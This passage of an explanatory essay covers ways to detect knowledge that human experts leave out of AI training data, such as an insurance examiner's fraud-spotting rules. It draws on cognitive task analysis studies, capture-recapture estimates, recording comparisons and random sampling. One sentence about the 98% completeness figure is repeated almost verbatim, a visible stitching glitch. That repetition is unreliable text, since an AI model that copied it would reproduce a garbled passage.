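Corruption is even harder to detect in written answers. Gibberish made of tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have an average loss of about 11 per token or more, while a normal answer of 200 tokens might have an average loss of 1.50. If the examiner changes one word in that answer so that the policy appears to cover frost damage, and that word has a loss of 6, the average rises only to 1.52. An AI system with access to the policy could catch the error by comparing the two, but it couldn't catch an error that depends on something only the examiner knows.

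*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* concludes that finding the true error rate requires people to review the documents. For the flood files, the insurer would need a reviewer who understands the exclusion and didn't learn it from the examiner's guide.

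## Detecting what has been left out

A reviewer who knows how local fraudsters work may notice that the examiner's guide never mentions invoice numbers. The omission alone doesn't show that the examiner is hiding something, because experts leave out a great deal even when they are trying to explain everything.

### How much experts omit without meaning to

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons as each taught a colonoscopy to a junior doctor. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the same surgeons in detail and used their answers to make a checklist of 26 essential steps and 16 decisions (14 in one passage of the paper), such as how hard a doctor can push without causing harm.

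| | Steps mentioned | Steps for which the surgeon explained how | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

A checklist built from interviews with experts leaves out anything they all overlooked, so the real gaps may be larger than those it reveals. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reduced this problem by interviewing three surgeons for its reference list in addition to the three it tested. The tested surgeons left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the throat that lets a patient breathe, though the list had only five decisions.

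Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt (a tube that carries blood past an injury) in the main artery of the thigh. Those who described it unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* repeats a figure of about 70% for medical experts in general, but studies this small are weak support for such a broad claim. Handling claims involves more reading and less manual skill, so the share of decisions a claims examiner omits could be quite different.

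The usual explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic. A surgeon who has performed an operation a thousand times no longer has to think through each step, and so can't easily list them. *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction* (Jury, 2015) cites research by David Feldon in which people made more errors describing their own methods as their skill improved. Experts also sometimes unknowingly invented plausible reasons for things they had done automatically. The examiner's guide could therefore contain a false explanation that she sincerely believes.

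Knowledge can also be missing for more ordinary reasons. Sundaresan (2026) argues in *Hivemind* that most unshared knowledge in organisations stays unshared because people are busy, nobody asks them, or they don't know who would find it useful.

### Interviewing an expert step by step

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what decisions and knowledge lie behind skilled work. Yates and Feldon (2011), in *Advancing the practice of cognitive task analysis*, identified more than 100 versions. At the insurer, the version that Jury used would work like this:

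1. The interviewer reads the claims manuals and learns the basic vocabulary.
2. She works out what kinds of knowledge the job requires, such as facts, actions and decisions.
3. She interviews several examiners separately, going through each part of the job and asking what they do, what they look for and how they choose between options.
4. She turns each interview into a list of actions and decisions, and each examiner corrects his or her own list.
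5. She merges the lists, and another examiner checks the result.

The questions in step 3 matter a great deal. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (Koh, Koedinger and colleagues, 2015) analyses 473 responses by one experienced interviewer to six biology experts. In 171 of them, the interviewer repeated or paraphrased what the expert had said to check it. In another 78, the interviewer asked for the steps of a task, and in 68, how the expert chose between alternatives.

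Certain words suggest that something is missing from an expert's account. If an examiner says she "determines" whether a bill is genuine, the interviewer should ask what would make it look false. The phrase "my gut told me" is another such sign.

In the 2014 study, surgeons described 20 of 46 steps before the interviewer prompted them and a total of 31 afterwards. Prompting therefore recovered about 42% of the missing steps, but a third of all the steps were still left out. Clark and colleagues report that the full interview produced a description about 70% more complete and accurate than the unaided ones, but they used it with only one surgeon, who may simply have been good at explaining things.

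Jury's results show how much interviewing several experts can add. He interviewed three teachers about how they taught essay writing, and the final merged list had 333 steps. Each teacher supplied only 38–45% of them, even in structured interviews. His published totals imply that any two teachers together supplied about 72% on average, and all three about 98%. The last figure overstates how complete three interviews are, because the list came almost entirely from these three people.

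 The last figure flatters the method, because the list came almost entirely from these three people.

When the three teachers reviewed their own lists, one added no steps, another added six and the third added two. None added any decisions. Asking a second expert what is missing is evidently much more effective than asking the first expert whether she has forgotten anything.

The recovered knowledge seems useful. The neonatal review cites a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations, enough to move an average trainee to about the 81st percentile. However, Feldon and Stowe point out in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* that earlier studies did not separate the effects of better content and better lesson design.

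The main drawback is the amount of work required. Sullivan and colleagues put it at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends allowing three to six months, typically with more than 15 experts.

These studies produced material for teaching or assessing people. Developers of expert systems, an older kind of AI that often followed hand-written rules, also used cognitive task analysis. Szymanski and colleagues didn't check the chatbot experts' answers against a list made this way.

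### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Comparing two experts' lists can also give a rough estimate of how much is missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one examiner lists 40 rules for spotting fraud, another lists 30, and 20 rules are on both lists. The first examiner named two thirds of the second one's rules, so she probably named about two thirds of all the rules there are. That puts the total at

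40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two lists contain 50 different rules, so about ten remain unseen. With lists this short, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 20.

The calculation assumes that whether one examiner lists a rule is unrelated to whether the other does. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that this kind of assumption is hard to verify. The table shows what can happen if the examiners hide rules or copy from each other.

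| What the examiners do | First list | Second list | On both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lists what she can recall | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Both also know another 15 rules and hide them | 40 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 75 |
| The second copies some rules from the first | 40 | 30 | 28 | 43 | 60 |
| Each hides five of the 20 shared rules, but not the same five | 35 | 25 | 10 | 88 | 60 |

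If both examiners hide the same 15 rules, their lists look the same as before, so the insurer still expects to find ten more rules when 25 are missing. If the examiners copy from each other, the lists look nearly complete, and if they hide different rules, the insurer greatly overestimates how many are missing.

Honest experts can also make the estimate too low, because some rules are easier to recall than others. Suppose there are 30 textbook rules that each examiner mentions 90% of the time, and 30 subtle ones that each mentions 20% of the time. On average, two examiners would list 33 rules each, with about 25 on both lists, so the estimate would be about 43 instead of 60. *Maximum likelihood abundance estimation from capture-recapture data* (2025) warns that ignoring such differences can seriously bias the result.

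A third list lets the insurer relax the assumption for pairs of examiners. According to *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), the standard models for several lists still assume that no interaction involves all the lists at once. That assumption fails if every examiner hides the same rules.

Differences between jobs cause the opposite error, an overestimate. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* lists 21 sub-steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists in the same spinal operation. The surgeons' and nurses' lists share 18 sub-steps, which gives an estimated total of about 23. The surgeons' and anaesthetists' lists share only five, which gives an estimate of 92, although all three lists together contain about 40.

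Jury's teachers may have had a milder version of this problem. About 255 of the steps each came from only one of the three teachers, and an estimate based on the overlaps between them puts the total at roughly 460, well above the 333 on the final list. Yet the fourth teacher, who checked the merged list, added very few. She may have found it hard to think beyond a list that already looked complete. Or the teachers may have worked differently, in which case many of the "missing" steps were never part of the others' methods.

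*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes how engineers have used the method to estimate how many defects two inspectors missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) applied it to networks of cause-and-effect statements. The use closest to AI training data is probably a version for Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, reported in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023). That version correctly estimated the number of missing entries in five of the eight categories tested.

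That survey also warns that the samples have to come from the real world, not from the database. If two reviewers each list the rules they find in the examiner's guide, the overlap between their lists can show how many rules in the guide they missed, but it reveals nothing about the rules the examiner left out.

### Comparing the guide with her work

An employer with recordings of the examiner's screen can check them for things she does but never mentions. If she opens several old repair invoices before sending a claim to the investigators, and her guide doesn't cover old invoices, an interviewer can show her the recording and ask what she was looking for.

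*Dissecting cardiac surgery* used video clips of bypass operations to prompt nine specialists in this way. The interviews produced 137 items, including 33 decisions and 43 pitfalls. In the study by Clark and colleagues, surgeons also described the steps more completely when they had instruments and visual aids in front of them.

If the recordings reveal nothing, the insurer could have someone follow her guide on 1,000 old claims and see where the results differ from her decisions. Suppose they differ on 100. Some of these will be borderline claims that she might decide differently on another day. But if she gets the same 100 files again months later and makes the same decision on 90 of them, she is probably using a rule that isn't in the guide, though the test won't identify the rule.

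### Testing on cases she didn't choose

Missing files are much easier to find if the insurer has a register of all claims. When the examiner hides 40 of 50 exceptions, the register shows which claim numbers have no file and perhaps how much the insurer paid on each. Random loss would rarely remove so many of the exceptions, so somebody or something probably selected them. The explanation may be innocent, for example if the legal department keeps files on unusual claims in a separate cabinet.

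If the insurer has no register, it can pick new claims at random and have an examiner from another branch decide them. About 15 out of 300 would be exceptions, while the insurer would expect only three based on the first examiner's files. A model trained on those files might get 12 of the 15 wrong.

Detecting rare cases takes a larger sample. If one claim in 200 involves a particular problem, the insurer needs about 600 random claims for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Deliberately collecting unusual claims would require a smaller sample, but someone has to know which kinds to look for.

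Software can help by searching for kinds of claim that the training data covers thinly. It converts each claim into an embedding, then measures each new claim's distance from the nearest training examples. If late claims with a hospital stay make up 2% of new claims but only 0.2% of her files, they will tend to stand out. Claims that are rare everywhere will also look thinly covered, so the difference between the two shares is what matters.

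These searches can't find a missing cue when every file is present, because the files look complete. Claims that investigators later confirmed as fraud are a better test. If the model missed most of the confirmed frauds with consecutive invoice numbers, someone might notice that pattern. This is possible only if investigators have already caught such frauds by other means.

Developers routinely test AI systems on separately collected data and look for gaps in coverage. They usually do this to find where a model will fail, whatever the reason. No published study appears to have tested whether these methods can detect an expert who is deliberately withholding knowledge.

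### Changes after people learn what the data is for

A contributor's work may change once she knows that it will train an AI system. Suppose she explained her decision in 60 of the last 100 case notes she wrote before an insurer announced that it would train a system on them, and in 40 of the next 100. The margin of error on that 20-point drop is about 14 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

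But there may have been a storm that month. If examiners at another branch, who hadn't heard about the AI, also went from 60% to 50%, the announcement can explain at most the other ten points of her drop, which is within the margin of error. To tell whether the announcement had an effect, the insurer would need several times as many notes from her, or results from a whole group of examiners.

The ultimatum-game experiments by Treiman and colleagues give this method the most direct evidence, among all these methods, from people who knew they were training an AI. But the experiments compared groups, so they could not show which participants had changed their behaviour. An employer would also need records from before the announcement, and using those records for training could itself give staff a reason to hold back.

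### Unwilling or unable?

Even if the insurer is sure that something is missing, it still has to work out why. Suppose 1,000 examiners all know about the invoice numbers. Fifty deliberately leave them out of their guides. The other 950 are honest, but 70% of them unintentionally leave the numbers out, the same rate at which the surgeons omitted their decisions. That makes 665 honest omissions and 50 deliberate ones, so only 7% of the examiners who left out the invoice numbers did so deliberately.

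A structured interview improves the odds only slightly. If a third of the honest examiners still don't mention the invoice numbers, about 317 honest people will leave them out, along with the 50 who are hiding them. An examiner in this group has about a 14% chance of being dishonest. Several gaps in one person's guide may be weaker evidence of dishonesty than they seem, because someone who is bad at explaining one rule is probably bad at explaining others.

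An expert may find the knowledge she uses most often the hardest to put into words. She might therefore leave out exactly the knowledge that makes her valuable, and seem suspicious, without meaning to hide anything. If Feldon's findings apply to claims work, the best examiners could appear to be withholding the most.

An old email in which she explained the invoice numbers to a colleague would be better evidence, because it would show that she could put the rule into words. She might still have left it out because she forgot it, assumed that everyone knew it or had promised the fraud unit to keep it confidential. If the insurer then asks her and she denies comparing invoices, although recordings show her doing it every day, deliberate concealment becomes much more likely. Even then, she could be misdescribing a habit she is barely aware of.

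An employer could estimate how many of its examiners are withholding knowledge without being able to tell which ones. It might guarantee the jobs of a randomly chosen half of them and then interview everyone in the same way. If 45% of those with the guarantee mention the invoice numbers, compared with 30% of the others, roughly 15% of examiners could explain the rule but wouldn't without a guarantee. This assumes that the guarantee changes only their willingness to share, and not how hard they try to remember.

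If the insurer accused everyone who didn't mention the rule in the interview, it would accuse about six honest examiners for each dishonest one. This would make sense only if the benefit of catching one person who hides knowledge were more than six times the harm of a false accusation, which could include losing someone whose expertise the insurer still hasn't recorded. Another interview would be much cheaper, and it might recover the rule from the honest examiners.

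Suspicion can also affect colleagues who were never accused. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers which found that close monitoring by supervisors reduced knowledge sharing by damaging the relationship between officers and their supervisors. In another study he cites, monitoring meant to help employees develop was associated with more sharing, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct had no significant effect.
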